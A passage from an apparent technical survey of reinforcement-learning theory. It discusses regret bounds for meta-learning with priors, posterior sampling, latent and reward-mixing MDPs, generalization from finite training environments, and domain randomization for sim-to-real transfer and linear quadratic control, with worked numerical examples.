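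The regularisation strength λ controls how much the agent relies on W. Müller and Pacchiano recommend λ = 1/(KH × variance), and say that the regret then grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the variance. However, their bound also contains the factor √(4 + c/λ), where c is a constant, and this factor becomes very large at the recommended λ. Once KH times the variance is much larger than 1, the bound grows in proportion to K, so the claimed improvement disappears.

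Their general bound can still be used to compare two settings of λ. If λ is very large, the agent ignores its data and always plays the best policy for the average environment. Its regret is then at most about H × KH × √variance, which is proportional to K. If λ is about 1, the agent learns from its data, and its regret is at most of order Hd√(d′KH) when the variance is small. By these bounds, relying on the average environment is better for up to about d²d′/variance transitions. With d = d′ = 5, H = 10 and a variance of 0.0001, this is 1.25 million transitions, or 125,000 episodes. At that point the bounds allow a loss of about 1 per episode, out of a maximum reward of 10. As in Theorem 4.1, knowing D helps for a limited time, which is longer when D is more concentrated.

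The agent has to estimate W from earlier environments. It can average its estimates of their matrices, but the error bound for this average depends on the environment it explored least well, so the bound doesn't go to zero as the number of environments grows. It can also fit a single matrix to the transitions from all of them. The noise then shrinks with more environments, but the fit is biased if the agent visited different features in different environments.

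### Regret against an oracle that knows D

The algorithms of Zhou and colleagues use shared features that describe optimal values instead of transition probabilities, and they learn both the mean and the spread of the weights across environments. The agent explores the first environments without a learned prior. For each later environment, it estimates the weights of every past environment by least squares, uses their average as the mean of its prior, and explores by Thompson sampling.

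If the agent also has to estimate the spread, the algorithm adds a constant to the estimated variances as a safety margin. Otherwise, if the first few customers of a shop happened to be very similar, the estimated spread would be nearly zero, and the agent would treat every new customer as a copy of the average and stop exploring.

Learning the spread makes the guarantee much weaker. The learned prior improves the meta-regret bound only after about H²K² environments, compared with H² when the spread is known. In the paper's simulation of product recommendations, H was 5 and K was 200, so the bound would improve only after about one million customers instead of 25. The simulation had only 100 customers, but the version without a learned prior still had 32% higher Bayesian regret than the algorithm that learned the spread. A third method, which learned a prior but planned only one step ahead,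 did better than the version without a learned prior at first but fell behind later.

The oracle is also a weak reference point in theory, because its regret bound per environment, H³S^(3/2)√(AK), is 632 times the minimax rate √(SAH³K) for the robot with 20 squares. Even with a known spread, the bound on the extra loss from not knowing D falls below the minimax rate only after H⁵S² environments, or 40 million warehouses for this robot. The proof of the single-environment bound covers only the case with one feature per state-action pair, where features don't reduce the number of unknowns.

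### Posterior sampling under any distribution

Posterior sampling applies Thompson sampling to whole environments. The agent starts with a prior over environments. Before each episode, it samples one environment from the posterior given its data so far, computes the optimal policy for that environment, and follows that policy for the episode. If the prior is D, the agent uses full knowledge of D.

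Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that its Bayesian regret is at most of order

√(SAH³K) + S²AH²,

up to logarithmic factors, for every prior. Rewards are between 0 and 1 per step. The first term is the minimax rate. Earlier proofs for arbitrary priors gave a larger bound, and the sharper ones required, for example, that the transition probabilities of different state-action pairs be independent under the prior. Distributions over warehouses rarely satisfy this, because a floor that is slippery in one aisle is probably slippery in the next.

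Given the data, the true and sampled environments have the same distribution, so their optimal values are equal on average. The expected regret of an episode is therefore the expected difference between the chosen policy's value in the sampled environment and its value in the true one. This difference is hard to bound because the sampled transition probabilities and values depend on each other, and a bound that holds for all possible values at once adds a factor of √S. Goo and Hong compare each environment with the observed frequencies. The factor then applies only to the difference between the two environments' values, which shrinks as the agent learns.

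For the robot, the second term is 160,000. The first term exceeds it only after 320,000 episodes, so the optimal rate applies only to long practice.

The theorem shows that posterior sampling is never much worse than the best algorithm without a prior, but it does not show that a good prior helps. Regret has to grow at the minimax rate only for the hardest priors. On the list with two slot machines, for example, posterior sampling has a total regret of about 0.73 however long it plays, while the bound grows with √K.

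Shared features do change the rate. In a linear-mixture MDP, the transition probabilities are weighted sums of d known functions of the state, the action and the next state, and only the weights differ between environments. If the rewards are known, Goo and Hong prove a regret of order d√(H³K) for any prior over the weights. This is again the minimax rate, and it does not depend on S or A. The theorem assumes exact posterior sampling and exact planning, which can both be hard to compute for a general prior. It also assumes that the prior is correct, but an agent that has learned D from a sample has only an approximation.

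### Regret in a single environment

Bayesian regret is an average over environments, so it can be small even when an algorithm fails in rare ones, as PCE can. Its list may miss environments with a total probability of up to 6/√K, which is 6% at K = 10,000, and the proof allows a complete loss in them. This barely raises the average regret, adding at most 6√K. Suppose a rare warehouse has the usual pad in the usual corner and a second pad next to the robot's starting square. The policy for the usual corner earns exactly its stored value, so PCE never deletes it, and the robot walks past the nearer pad in every episode.

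As with suboptimality in instance, Markov's inequality implies that the regret in an environment with probability p is at most 1/p times the average. That is a factor of 50 for 50 equally likely warehouses and 10,000 for a warehouse that occurs once in 10,000 draws. Mutti and Tamar instead bound the regret in the worst environment, but they need a finite list of environments that is known perfectly. Brunskill and Li's guarantee also holds for each environment separately, but only for those common enough to appear in the early phase. For shared linear features, Müller and Pacchiano leave the worst case to future work.

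## Bounds for agents that must infer a hidden environment

A robot that gets only one episode in a new warehouse has to find out which environment it is in while it works, without thousands of practice episodes. The fair benchmark is then the Bayes-optimal policy, whose average value lies between that of the best memoryless policy and that of an agent that knows its environment. Learning such a policy is difficult because the learner may never find out which environments its data came from, and because the number of possible policies with memory is very large.

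### How limited training creates partial observability

Memory can matter even when the agent sees the complete state. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) gives the example of an agent that has to name the item of clothing in a picture. A wrong name gives a reward of −1 and the agent tries again, while the right name ends the episode with a reward of 0. The picture determines the name, so this is an ordinary MDP, and its optimal policy gives the right name on the first try. A standard algorithm learns to do this for the training pictures. For a new picture, it gives the name it finds most likely, and if that is wrong, it repeats the same name because the picture hasn't changed.

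Suppose the training data leave four possibilities for a new picture: shirt (64%), T-shirt (16%), coat (16%) and dress (4%). A policy that always answers "shirt" never finishes in 36% of cases. The best policy that sees only the picture has to guess at random. If it guesses the correct name with probability q, it needs 1/q guesses on average. The average over the four names is lowest when it guesses each name in proportion to the square root of that name's probability of being correct. The guessing probabilities are then 4/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 1/9, and the policy makes 2.24 wrong guesses on average. An agent that remembers its guesses can try the names from most to least likely, and makes 0.6 wrong guesses on average.

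A policy that was also given the number of guesses so far could go down the list too, since reaching the third guess means the first two were wrong. A step counter is not enough in general, because in the earlier ten-step example with left, right and safe actions, the agent has to remember the rewards it received.

The argument applies beyond images. After training on finitely many environments, the agent's data fit many MDPs. Ghosh and colleagues model the test as a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which one of these MDPs is drawn according to its probability given the data, and the agent sees the state but not which MDP it is in. If the agent's prior is correct, a policy's expected test return equals its value in the POMDP, so the Bayes-optimal policy is the best one for the test.

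That policy may take actions that are suboptimal in every possible environment. For example, a robot zookeeper can find the otters by reading a map or by peeking through the windows. Peeking works 95% of the time. The map is better in every training zoo because the robot has learned to read those maps perfectly. In a new zoo, peeking is better if the robot misreads more than 5% of new maps.

An agent needs no memory if one policy is optimal in every MDP that fits the data. But Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal in many of these MDPs, though not all, can still do badly. Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere doesn't solve the problem, because the right amount depends on how uncertain the agent is in each situation. Their training method, which is based on this idea, improved test scores in several video games.

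### Latent MDPs and their planners

In a latent MDP, each episode takes place in one of m environments, drawn at random and hidden from the learner. The learner plays K episodes and looks for the best policy whose memory lasts a single episode. An agent that knows the model can track the probability of each environment. Suppose warehouses of type A and type B are equally likely, and moves succeed with probability 0.9 in type A and 0.7 in type B. A successful first move raises the probability of type A from 50% to 56%, and a failed first move lowers it to 25%.

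Computing the best policy with memory is PSPACE-hard even when the model is known, and so is thought to be harder than any problem in NP. *RL for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2021) therefore assumes a planning oracle, a routine that takes a model and returns a policy with value at least ρ₁V\* − ρ₂, where V\* is the value of the best policy with memory. The paper measures regret against ρ₁V\* − ρ₂ instead of V\*.

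The reward that low regret guarantees depends on which planner serves as the oracle. A planner that divides the possible beliefs into a grid of width w has ρ₁ = 1 and ρ₂ = wH², and its running time grows like (1/w) to a power proportional to m. For H = 10, losing at most one unit of reward requires w to be at most 0.01. A planner that returns the best memoryless policy has ρ₂ = 0 but guarantees only ρ₁ = 1/m, because the optimal policy for the most rewarding environment earns at least 1/m of the total possible across all of them. With four environments, a learner could have no regret against this planner while earning a quarter of what is possible.

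### The exponential lower bound

Kwon and colleagues prove that some latent MDPs with m environments require on the order of (SA/m)^m/ε² episodes, however good the planner is. For the robot with S = 20 and A = 4, the numerator is 1,600 for two environments, about 1 million for five and about 1.1 billion for ten. Transitions in these hard cases are deterministic, so each environment would be easy to learn on its own.

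Suppose, for example, that an episode has two steps with ten actions each, and one secret action is correct at each step. In environment 1, the correct first action leads to a green room and any other leads to a red room. In environment 2, the colours are swapped. If the environments are equally likely, the agent sees green half the time whatever it does, so it cannot tell from the colour whether its first action was correct. The only reward is for taking the correct second action in the green room of environment 1. The agent therefore has to try up to 100 combinations of actions. If it knew the environment, the colour would show whether the first action was correct, and it could find the two actions separately in about 20 tries.

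The bound is exponential in the number of environments but not in the length of the episode. Kwon and colleagues give three sets of conditions under which learning takes a polynomial number of episodes:

- *The learner finds out the environment after each episode.* A doctor might get a confirmed diagnosis once the treatment is over. The learner then keeps separate counts for each environment and adds bonuses for actions it has seldom tried. The planner takes these bonuses into account, but the agent can't observe them during the episode, since they would reveal the environment. The regret is of order HS√(mAHK). With five warehouses, the robot needs about 8 million episodes for an average loss of one reward out of ten, compared with its oracle's guarantee.
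- *The environments differ clearly, and the learner starts with a good model.* Any two environments must differ by at least δ at every state and action, and the episode must be long enough to identify the environment afterwards. The regret is of the same order. In simulations without a good initial model, the learner got stuck with a wrong model and a worse policy.
- *Short experiments can tell the environments apart.* This removes the need for a good initial model. Clear differences are still necessary, and so is a known policy that reaches every state in every environment. In simulations with seven states, two actions and three environments, the method used a million short episodes to build its first model, and failed when δ was below 0.2.

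The robot's warehouses don't meet the requirement that environments differ at every state and action, because pushing against a wall has the same result on a slippery floor as on a dry one.

### Environments that differ only in rewards

In a reward-mixing MDP, the hidden environments share their transition probabilities and differ only in rewards. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Mixing MDPs with a Few Latent Contexts are Learnable*, show that it takes on the order of

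(SA)^min(2m−1, H)/ε²

episodes to find a policy within ε of the best policy with memory. This leaves out a factor that is polynomial in H and the number of possible reward values, raised to the same power.

The exponent comes from the need to observe several rewards in the same episode. Suppose the actions left and right each give a reward of 1 in half of all episodes. Either exactly one of them gives the reward in each episode, or both do in half of the episodes and neither does in the rest. Each action has the same average reward in both cases, but an agent that gets nothing from left should switch to right only in the first case. The learner has to try both actions in the same episode to distinguish the two cases.

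The algorithm has three steps:

1. It explores so that it visits each combination of up to 2m − 1 state-action pairs often, if a policy can easily reach all of them in one episode, and less often otherwise. It records how often their rewards occur together.
2. It searches for any reward-mixing MDP that reproduces these frequencies.
3. It returns the optimal policy for that MDP.

The MDP it finds may not be the true one. For example, if episodes never visit a state twice, the data can't show how two rewards in that state are related. The proof shows that this doesn't matter, because if two models with m environments each agree on all combinations of up to 2m − 1 rewards, they predict nearly the same episodes for every policy, including policies with memory.

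For the robot, (SA)^(2m−1) is 512,000 with two environments and 3.3 billion with three. The two-environment figure falls to 6,400 if both environments are equally likely, because pairs of rewards then determine the triples. If every reward is deterministic once the environment is fixed, the exponent grows only with log m. In general, Kwon and colleagues prove a lower bound with an exponent of order √m for small enough ε. In their hard cases, rewards look like independent coin tosses unless the agent plays one particular sequence of actions. An agent that could see the rewards of all actions at every step would need only polynomially many episodes.

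### A few hidden environments with different transitions

If the transition probabilities also differ, the learner can't explore first and study the rewards later, since the hidden environment affects which states it reaches. Until 2024, known methods for this case needed a number of episodes of order A^H or required strong assumptions. Kwon, Mannor and colleagues (2024), in *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable*, gave an algorithm that needs neither. It assumes a fixed number of environments m and episodes longer than 2m steps, and the number of episodes it needs is of order

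(m⁴S⁶A⁴H⁷)^(2m−1) × m⁴H²/ε²,

up to logarithmic factors and a factor for the size of the model class. Like the lower bound of 2021, this is a polynomial in S and A with an exponent proportional to m.

The learner keeps a set of models that fit its data. As long as two of them differ in their predictions of what happens under some memoryless policy, it adds that policy to a collection. It then plays episodes that switch between policies in the collection at up to 2m − 1 points, sometimes taking a random action at the switch. Once the models agree, it returns the optimal policy for any one of them. Testing memoryless policies is enough because models that agree closely on all of them also agree on policies with memory, though the error grows by a factor whose exponent is 2m − 1.

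For the robot with two environments, the first factor alone is about 10⁵⁵, while A^H is only about 1 million. With these values of S and A, the new bound is smaller only for episodes longer than about 140 steps. The theorem is therefore important for understanding how sample complexity grows with H, but is of no use for estimating how much data the robot needs.

### Environments that every move helps to identify

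The cost is lower if every move provides evidence about the environment. Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs*, assume that, for every state and action, the next-state distributions of any two environments differ by at least δ in total variation. They show that the episode must have on the order of

log(m/ε)/δ²

steps for learning with polynomially many episodes to be possible. This is also about how long it takes to identify the environment. After W steps, the most likely environment is wrong with probability at most m × exp(−δ²(W − 1)/2). With five environments and δ = 0.2, this falls to 10% after about 200 steps.

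With a slightly longer horizon, of order log(mS/(εδ))/δ², their algorithm needs on the order of m²S⁴A²H⁴/ε² episodes and doesn't need a good initial model. The constants are large, though. For five warehouses, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, the theorem requires episodes of at least 2,100 steps. The algorithm picks the model and the policy together. It considers pairs that fit the data and let the agent identify its environment early in the episode, and chooses the one with the highest predicted value.

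A variant requires only an optimal policy and one known exploration policy to reveal the environment, so it could allow moves such as pushing against a wall. It also needs some further conditions, and its bound grows as 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε².

Planning remains hard even when episodes are long. For a known model, Chen and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time is of order (SA) to the power 2 log(m/ε)/δ², and prove that no algorithm can be much faster under a standard assumption in complexity theory. In the five-warehouse example, the exponent is 196. The table lists each result's benchmark and the computation it assumes is available.

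| Result | Hidden environments | Benchmark | Assumed computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwon and colleagues, 2021 | Revealed after each episode, or clearly different | ρ₁V\* − ρ₂ | A planner with that guarantee |
| Kwon and colleagues, 2022 | Same transitions, different rewards | V\* | Exact planning, and a search for a matching model |
| Kwon and colleagues, 2024 | A few, with any transitions | V\* | Exact planning, and a search through all candidate models |
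| Chen and colleagues, 2024 | Different at every state and action | The best policy in a chosen class, possibly with memory | An exact search over pairs of model and policy |

### From sampled environments to the whole distribution

In a latent MDP, the learner can't choose to return to an environment, but a learner that trains in simulators can return any number of times and is limited by the number n of environments it has sampled from D. The earlier count of about log N/ε² environments still applies, but for policies with memory, log N is proportional to the number of possible histories, which grows exponentially with episode length.

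*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a policy that decides each month, for 65 months, whether to give a drug to a patient with prostate cancer, based on the history of a blood marker. The hidden environment is the patient, described by four numbers: the initial amounts of drug-sensitive and drug-resistant cells, their growth rate and the strength of competition between them. With n simulated patients, the paper's first theorem bounds the loss by about √(A × number of histories/n), up to logarithms and the maximum total reward. Even if the marker had only two levels, there would be about 10³⁹ histories, so the bound would require more than 10³⁹ simulated patients.

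Training worked with far fewer. In simulation, the learned policy extended the average time before the cancer progressed to 50.4 months, from 29.6 months under the rule used in a clinical trial. On 32 patients modelled on real ones, policies trained on a broad artificial population did about as well as policies trained on a population calibrated to those patients.

Their second theorem gives a possible explanation. If every policy's value changes smoothly with the patient's p parameters, the loss shrinks like n^(−1/p) in the number of patients n for p above 2, up to a logarithmic factor. For p = 4, halving the loss takes 16 times as many patients, and the bound no longer grows exponentially with the number of months. They show that values change smoothly if the next-state probabilities do. However, their tumour model is deterministic, so two slightly different patients have different exact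 cell counts, and the total variation distance between their next-state distributions is 1. The condition therefore fails for the model as they describe it. Applying the theorem would require adding noise to the model or restricting it to policies that react smoothly to small differences.

Without such structure, the exponential growth sometimes does occur. Tamar, Soudry and Zisselman (2021), in *Regularization Guarantees Generalization in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning through Algorithmic Stability*, construct 2^H environments, each with its own string of H binary digits. The states the agent visits usually reveal the string, and the right last action depends on it. When H = 10, there are 1,024 equally likely environments, and a sample of 1,024 misses about 37% of them. The policy that is best on the sample has no basis for choosing the last action in the missed environments, so its loss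 stays above a fixed amount.

The problem is hard because the agent has only one attempt. If it could play several episodes in the same environment, it could try a last action once, learn which one is better, and use that one from then on. Tamar and colleagues leave it as an open problem to find a training method that encourages this kind of exploration.

### Regularization and stability

Instead of counting policies, Tamar and colleagues bound how much the trained policy depends on any single environment. They add a penalty to the training objective, λ times the L2 norm of the action probabilities after each history, which pushes the policy towards choosing actions at random. The proof then has three steps:

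1. With the penalty, a policy that differs from the best one has a higher training cost, by at least an amount proportional to λ times the squared difference.
2. Removing one of the n environments changes the average cost by an amount proportional to 1/n times the difference between the policies. The two facts together limit the change in the policy to order 1/(λn).
3. If no single environment has much influence on the policy, its performance on the sample must be close to its average performance over D.

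The first two steps measure differences over the histories that occur, and the probabilities of those histories vary between environments. The bound therefore includes the square of D₀, the largest ratio between the probabilities of the same history in two environments. If moves fail with probability 0.1 in one warehouse and 0.3 in another, D₀ can reach 3¹⁰, or 59,049, after ten steps, and its square is about 3.5 billion. If the pads stand in different corners, a history with a reward in one corner is impossible in some warehouses, and D₀ is infinite. Adding a little noise to every transition makes D₀ finite, but it can still grow exponentially with H.

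For a finite list of environments, the bound depends on the probability of the rarest environment instead of D₀, because each environment appears many times in a large sample and removing one copy has little effect. With 50 equally likely warehouses, it guarantees a loss of at most one reward out of ten, at δ = 0.05, after about 13 billion sampled warehouses. This is far fewer than counting histories would require, but still far too many to be practical. The bound also assumes that the learner minimises the penalised objective exactly, which is intractable for all but small problems because there are so many histories.

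### Estimating the distribution itself

Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*, estimate D and then compute the Bayes-optimal policy for the estimate. They assume that p numbers describe each environment and that the learner knows these numbers for its n training environments. They estimate the density of D by placing a small bell curve around each of the n sampled points and averaging the curves.

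The proof does not count histories. An episode's total reward is at most H, so replacing D with the estimate changes the value of any policy, with or without memory, by at most H times the total difference between the two densities. The loss from planning with the wrong density is at most twice that. What remains is the error in estimating the density, which Rimon and colleagues bound by order

(log n/n)^(1/(2+p))

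for densities without abrupt jumps. The guarantee is linear in H, but the number of environments grows exponentially with p. Halving the error takes about eight times as many environments for p = 1 and 64 times as many for p = 4. For the tabular robot, whose environments have 1,760 parameters if each reward is 0 or 1, it takes about 10⁵³⁰ times as many.

When the environments come from a finite list and the learner can recognise each one during training, it can count how often each appears and plan for those frequencies. For the 50 warehouses, the bound of Rimon and colleagues then requires about 43,000 samples instead of 13 billion.

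Many distributions have few underlying parameters even if the environments look complicated. In one example from Rimon and colleagues, a robot moves in a plane and looks for a goal somewhere on a half-circle. States and actions are continuous, but a single angle describes the environment. The Bayes-optimal policy walks along the half-circle until it finds the goal, then goes straight there in later episodes. If the parameters lie near a low-dimensional plane, Rimon and colleagues first project them onto it with principal component analysis, and the exponent in the bound then depends on the lower dimension. Variation outside that plane adds a loss proportional to H², which sampling more environments does not remove.

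They also tried the idea on the half-circle with neural networks, by training on extra environments drawn from the estimated density. This improved average return with 20 or 30 training goals. With 10 goals, the method failed as badly as ordinary training, and with 40 goals, ordinary training was already close to optimal.

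## Domain randomization over physical parameters

Rimon and colleagues estimate D from a random sample of training environments. A robotics engineer usually has only one real robot, so the engineer has no such sample and has to choose D. In domain randomization, the engineer builds a simulator with adjustable physical parameters, such as friction, mass and motor delay. Each training episode draws new values for these parameters from D, and the trained policy then runs on the real robot. Here D describes the engineer's uncertainty about that one robot.

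### The sim-to-real gap

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, measure the result by the sim-to-real gap,

Gap(π) = max V(π′, M\*) − V(π, M\*),

where M\* is the real system and the maximum is over all policies π′. If we drew the real system from D, the average gap would be the suboptimality in instance of π. But the robot has to work in one particular system, where the gap may be much larger than the average.

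Chen and colleagues assume that the real system is one of the simulators, and that training finds the policy with the highest average value over a uniform D, among all policies with memory. This is the Bayes-optimal policy of a latent MDP. It may be extremely hard to find, but they place no limit on simulated experience. They ask how well this policy would do on the real system without any real data.

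### Finite sets of simulators

Let m be the number of simulators, and let T be a bound on their diameter (the average travel time between states). Rewards are between 0 and 1 per step. Without a bound on the diameter, the gap can be of order H, the worst possible. For example, suppose a robot must choose between two doors that lock behind it, and which one leads to the pad depends on the simulator. If the robot chooses the wrong door, it earns nothing for the whole episode.

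Chen and colleagues prove that the gap is at most of order

- T√(m³H log(mH)) for any m simulators,
- Tm³ log(mH) log²(SmH/δ)/δ⁴ if any two simulators are separated by at least δ in L1 distance at some state and action.

Both bounds grow more slowly than H, so the loss per step goes to zero as episodes get longer. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) later replaced log²(SmH/δ) with log²(S/δ²) in the second bound, which now grows with log H instead of log³ H.

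These bounds are useful only for very long episodes. Suppose the robot could be in any of ten warehouses and needs up to ten steps to cross the floor. If we ignore constants, the first bound is below H only when episodes are longer than about 1.7 million steps. At 100 million steps, it still allows a loss of 14% of H. With δ = 0.4, the second bound is smaller than the first only after about 22 billion steps.

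Without separation, the growth with √H is unavoidable. For any policy with memory, Chen and colleagues construct a set of m ≥ 100 simulators in which the policy's gap is at least of order √(TmH) when a particular one of them is the real system.

### The reduction to a learning problem

The trained policy is hard to analyse directly because we know only that no other policy has a higher average value. Chen and colleagues therefore compare it with a policy they design. If the designed policy has a gap of at most C in every simulator, the trained policy's average gap is also at most C. By Markov's inequality, its gap in any one of m equally likely simulators is then at most mC.

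To design the comparison policy, they treat one long episode as a learning problem. A learning algorithm chooses each action based on what has happened so far, so it is a policy with memory. For problems that never end, an algorithm's regret after H steps is Hρ minus the reward it collected, where ρ is the best long-run reward per step. Since the agent can get from any state to any other in about T steps, the best value of an H-step episode is within T of Hρ. An algorithm with regret R therefore has a gap of at most R + T.

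When the simulators are separated, the comparison policy rules them out one by one, like the identify-then-commit algorithm that Mutti and Tamar analyse. Without separation, some simulators may be too similar to tell apart, so Chen and colleagues use an optimistic learning algorithm that is given the list of simulators. Its regret is of order T√(mH log(mH)), and multiplying it by m gives the first bound. The factor m is needed only for a guarantee about one particular system. On average over the ten warehouses, the loss at 100 million steps is at most 1.4% instead of 14%.

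This argument depends on memory, because the comparison policies learn during the episode. A memoryless policy can lose a fixed amount at every step, as the always-safe policy does in the ten-step example, so its gap grows in proportion to H. This may help explain why engineers often train recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one step to the next. Such a network could, for example, infer the friction from how far the robot has just slid.

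*Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) extends the reduction to partially observed linear systems and replaces averaging with worst-case training. Minimizing the worst-case gap removes the factor m from the bound, because no comparison policy can have a smaller worst-case gap.

### Continuous ranges of parameters

Friction and mass vary continuously, so the probability of drawing exactly the real system is zero. For this case, Chen and colleagues assume that the trained policy's value changes smoothly near the real system, by at most L times the distance between two simulators. Let q be the probability that a random simulator is within ε of the real system. The gap is then at most of order

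T√(eH log(HN))/q + Lε,

where e and N are the eluder dimension and covering number of a function class that describes the simulators.

The factor 1/q replaces m and grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Suppose each parameter is uniform between 0 and 1, and a simulator counts as close if every parameter is within 0.05 of its real value. Then q is one in a thousand for three parameters and one in a million for six. If T = 10 and e equals the number of parameters, the bound is below H only for episodes longer than 300 million steps with three parameters and 600 trillion with six, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is a reason to randomize few parameters over narrow ranges that still include the real system. Without the smoothness assumption, the gap can be of order H even if the simulators have a low-rank structure.

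### Linear quadratic control

These bounds do not tell an engineer how to choose the range. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, study this choice in a standard control problem where we can calculate the cost of a controller exactly. The state x and the action u are lists of numbers, such as positions and forces, and

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ,

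where A and B are unknown matrices and wₜ is random noise. The controller is u = kx for a matrix of gains k. Its cost C(k, θ), where θ stands for the entries of A and B, is the long-run average of xᵀQx + uᵀRu. The matrices Q and R set the penalties for being away from zero and for using force. If the controller doesn't stabilize the system, x grows without limit and the cost is infinite. The excess cost, meaning the cost above the lowest possible in the real system, plays the role of the sim-to-real gap.

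The engineer runs K experiments on the real system with random actions and estimates θ by least squares. The data also determine an ellipsoid around the estimate that contains the true θ with probability at least 1 − δ, if K is large enough. The width of the ellipsoid shrinks like 1/√K. The paper compares three ways to choose a controller:

- Certainty equivalence minimizes the cost for the estimate, as if it were exact.
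- Robust control minimizes the largest excess cost over the ellipsoid.
- Domain randomization minimizes the average cost over a uniform distribution on the ellipsoid.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose x is a single number, xₜ₊₁ = axₜ + uₜ + wₜ with noise of variance 1, and the cost is the average of x² + 1,000u². The variance of x settles at 1/(1 − (a + k)²) if a + k is between −1 and 1, so

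C(k, a) = (1 + 1,000k²)/(1 − (a + k)²).

Fujinami and colleagues consider a system with a = 1.05, so x grows by 5% per step if left alone, but a is estimated as 1.01. Certainty equivalence gives k = −0.042. With this k, x in the real system still grows by about 0.8% per step, without limit.

Now suppose we average the cost over values of a from 0.96 to 1.06, a range centred on the same estimate. The average is infinite unless k is below −0.06, because otherwise some systems in the range would be unstable, and it is lowest at k = −0.082. This correction is stronger than the best one for the central estimate alone, because cost rises much faster as a system approaches instability than it falls as a system moves away from it.

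| Controller | Gain k | Cost if a = 1.01 | Cost if a = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | −0.042 | 43.9 | Infinite |
| Domain randomization, 0.96 to 1.06 | −0.082 | 55.6 | 122.7 |
| Robust control, 0.96 to 1.06 | −0.088 | 58.3 | 117.3 |
| Best for the true a | −0.042 or −0.106 | 43.9 | 112.4 |

If the estimate is right, averaging over the range gives a control cost 27% higher than trusting the estimate. The gap shrinks as data narrow the range. For a range from 1.00 to 1.02, the averaged controller has k = −0.045, close to the certainty-equivalent value.

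### Rates and burn-in

For all three methods, the bound on the excess cost falls like 1/K once there is enough data, because the estimation error is of order 1/√K and the cost near its minimum rises with the square of the error. In the table, F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much one experiment reveals about θ. G measures how quickly the cost rises if we design the controller for the wrong θ, and p is the number of unknown parameters. The burn-in is the number of experiments after which a bound holds, and the table gives only the factors that differ between methods. P is the size of a matrix that determines the optimal cost, and in the one-dimensional example it is the optimal cost itself, 112.4. Finally, b is the larger of 1 and the size of B.

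| Method | Main term of the bound | Burn-in factor | Burn-in factor in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | tr(GF⁻¹)/K | P¹⁰ | 3 × 10²⁰ |
| Domain randomization | tr(GF⁻¹)/K | P¹¹b¹⁶ | 4 × 10²² |
| Robust control | p‖GF⁻¹‖/K | the larger of P⁴ and 1/r² | 2 × 10⁸ |

No method can improve on tr(GF⁻¹)/K by more than a constant factor when K is large. The trace adds the contributions of the parameters, whereas the bound for robust control multiplies the largest contribution by p, the number of parameters. If one of ten parameters contributes 1 and the others 0.01 each, the trace is 1.09 and the robust bound is 10. Fujinami and colleagues conjecture that robust control really is slower but have not proved it.

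The bound for domain randomization has a constant of about 40 in front of the trace, of which about 8 comes from estimation error and 32 from the spread of the distribution. Concentrating the distribution on the estimate would remove the spread's contribution, but also the protection against a bad estimate. Fujinami and colleagues therefore choose the widest distribution that leaves the rate unchanged.

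Robust control's advantage is its shorter burn-in. The r in its burn-in measures how much the parameters can vary while a controller designed for one system in the range still stabilizes the others. In the example, r is 0.75, so P⁴ is the larger term. These burn-in figures are sufficient for the guarantees, but less data may be enough. Domain randomization has the longest burn-in in the table because the proof can't rule out a controller that does well on average over a wide range but very badly near the true system.

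Domain randomization looks better in the experiments. Fujinami and colleagues simulated a slightly unstable system with three state variables, using 500 random seeds. Domain randomization and robust control both stabilized the system with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. With more data, domain randomization improved faster than robust control and eventually matched certainty equivalence. They also controlled a pendulum, which is nonlinear, by planning a short way ahead and replanning at every step. Across 100 seeds, domain randomization again did better than certainty equivalence with little data and improved at the same rate with more data. They did not test robust control on the pendulum.

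### Finding the averaged controller

There is no known formula for the controller with the lowest average cost. Fujinami and colleagues used gradient descent on a sample of systems, leaving out those that the current controller didn't stabilize, but had no proof that it converges. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) then proved that gradient descent finds the best controller if the systems are similar enough. Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026), in *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis*, proved the same for a method that draws new systems at every step, which is closer to what engineers do. This method also gave better controllers for the same amount of computation. But their theorem requires the range to be no wider than 1/(50,000 × cost⁶), which is below 10⁻¹⁷ in the one-dimensional example. We found the minimum for a range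 of 0.1 without difficulty, so the condition is probably far stricter than necessary.

Sometimes no fixed gain works for all the systems. A later paper, *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of xₜ₊₁ = axₜ + uₜ, where a is either 1.1 or −1.1. With uₜ = kxₜ, stability requires a + k to be between −1 and 1, and no k achieves this for both values of a. The controller uₜ = −0.21xₜ₋₁, based on the previous state, stabilizes both. The previous state has the same sign as the current one when a is positive and the opposite sign when a is negative, so this input counteracts axₜ in both cases.

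They also randomized the mass and length of a linearized pendulum between 0.5 and 5. For ten sampled pendulums, the cost began to fall substantially only once the controller used the last five states. If the unknown sign is in the effect of the action, as in xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + buₜ + wₜ with b = 1.1 or −1.1, no linear controller stabilizes both systems, however much memory it has. A nonlinear controller could apply one action and determine the sign of b from the direction in which the state moves.

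### Fitting the distribution to recorded data

Fickinger and colleagues study offline domain randomization, in which the engineer fits the distribution to recorded transitions from the real system. They use a Gaussian distribution over the physical parameters ξ, and choose its mean and covariance to maximize

Σᵢ log E[P(sᵢ′ | sᵢ, aᵢ; ξ)],

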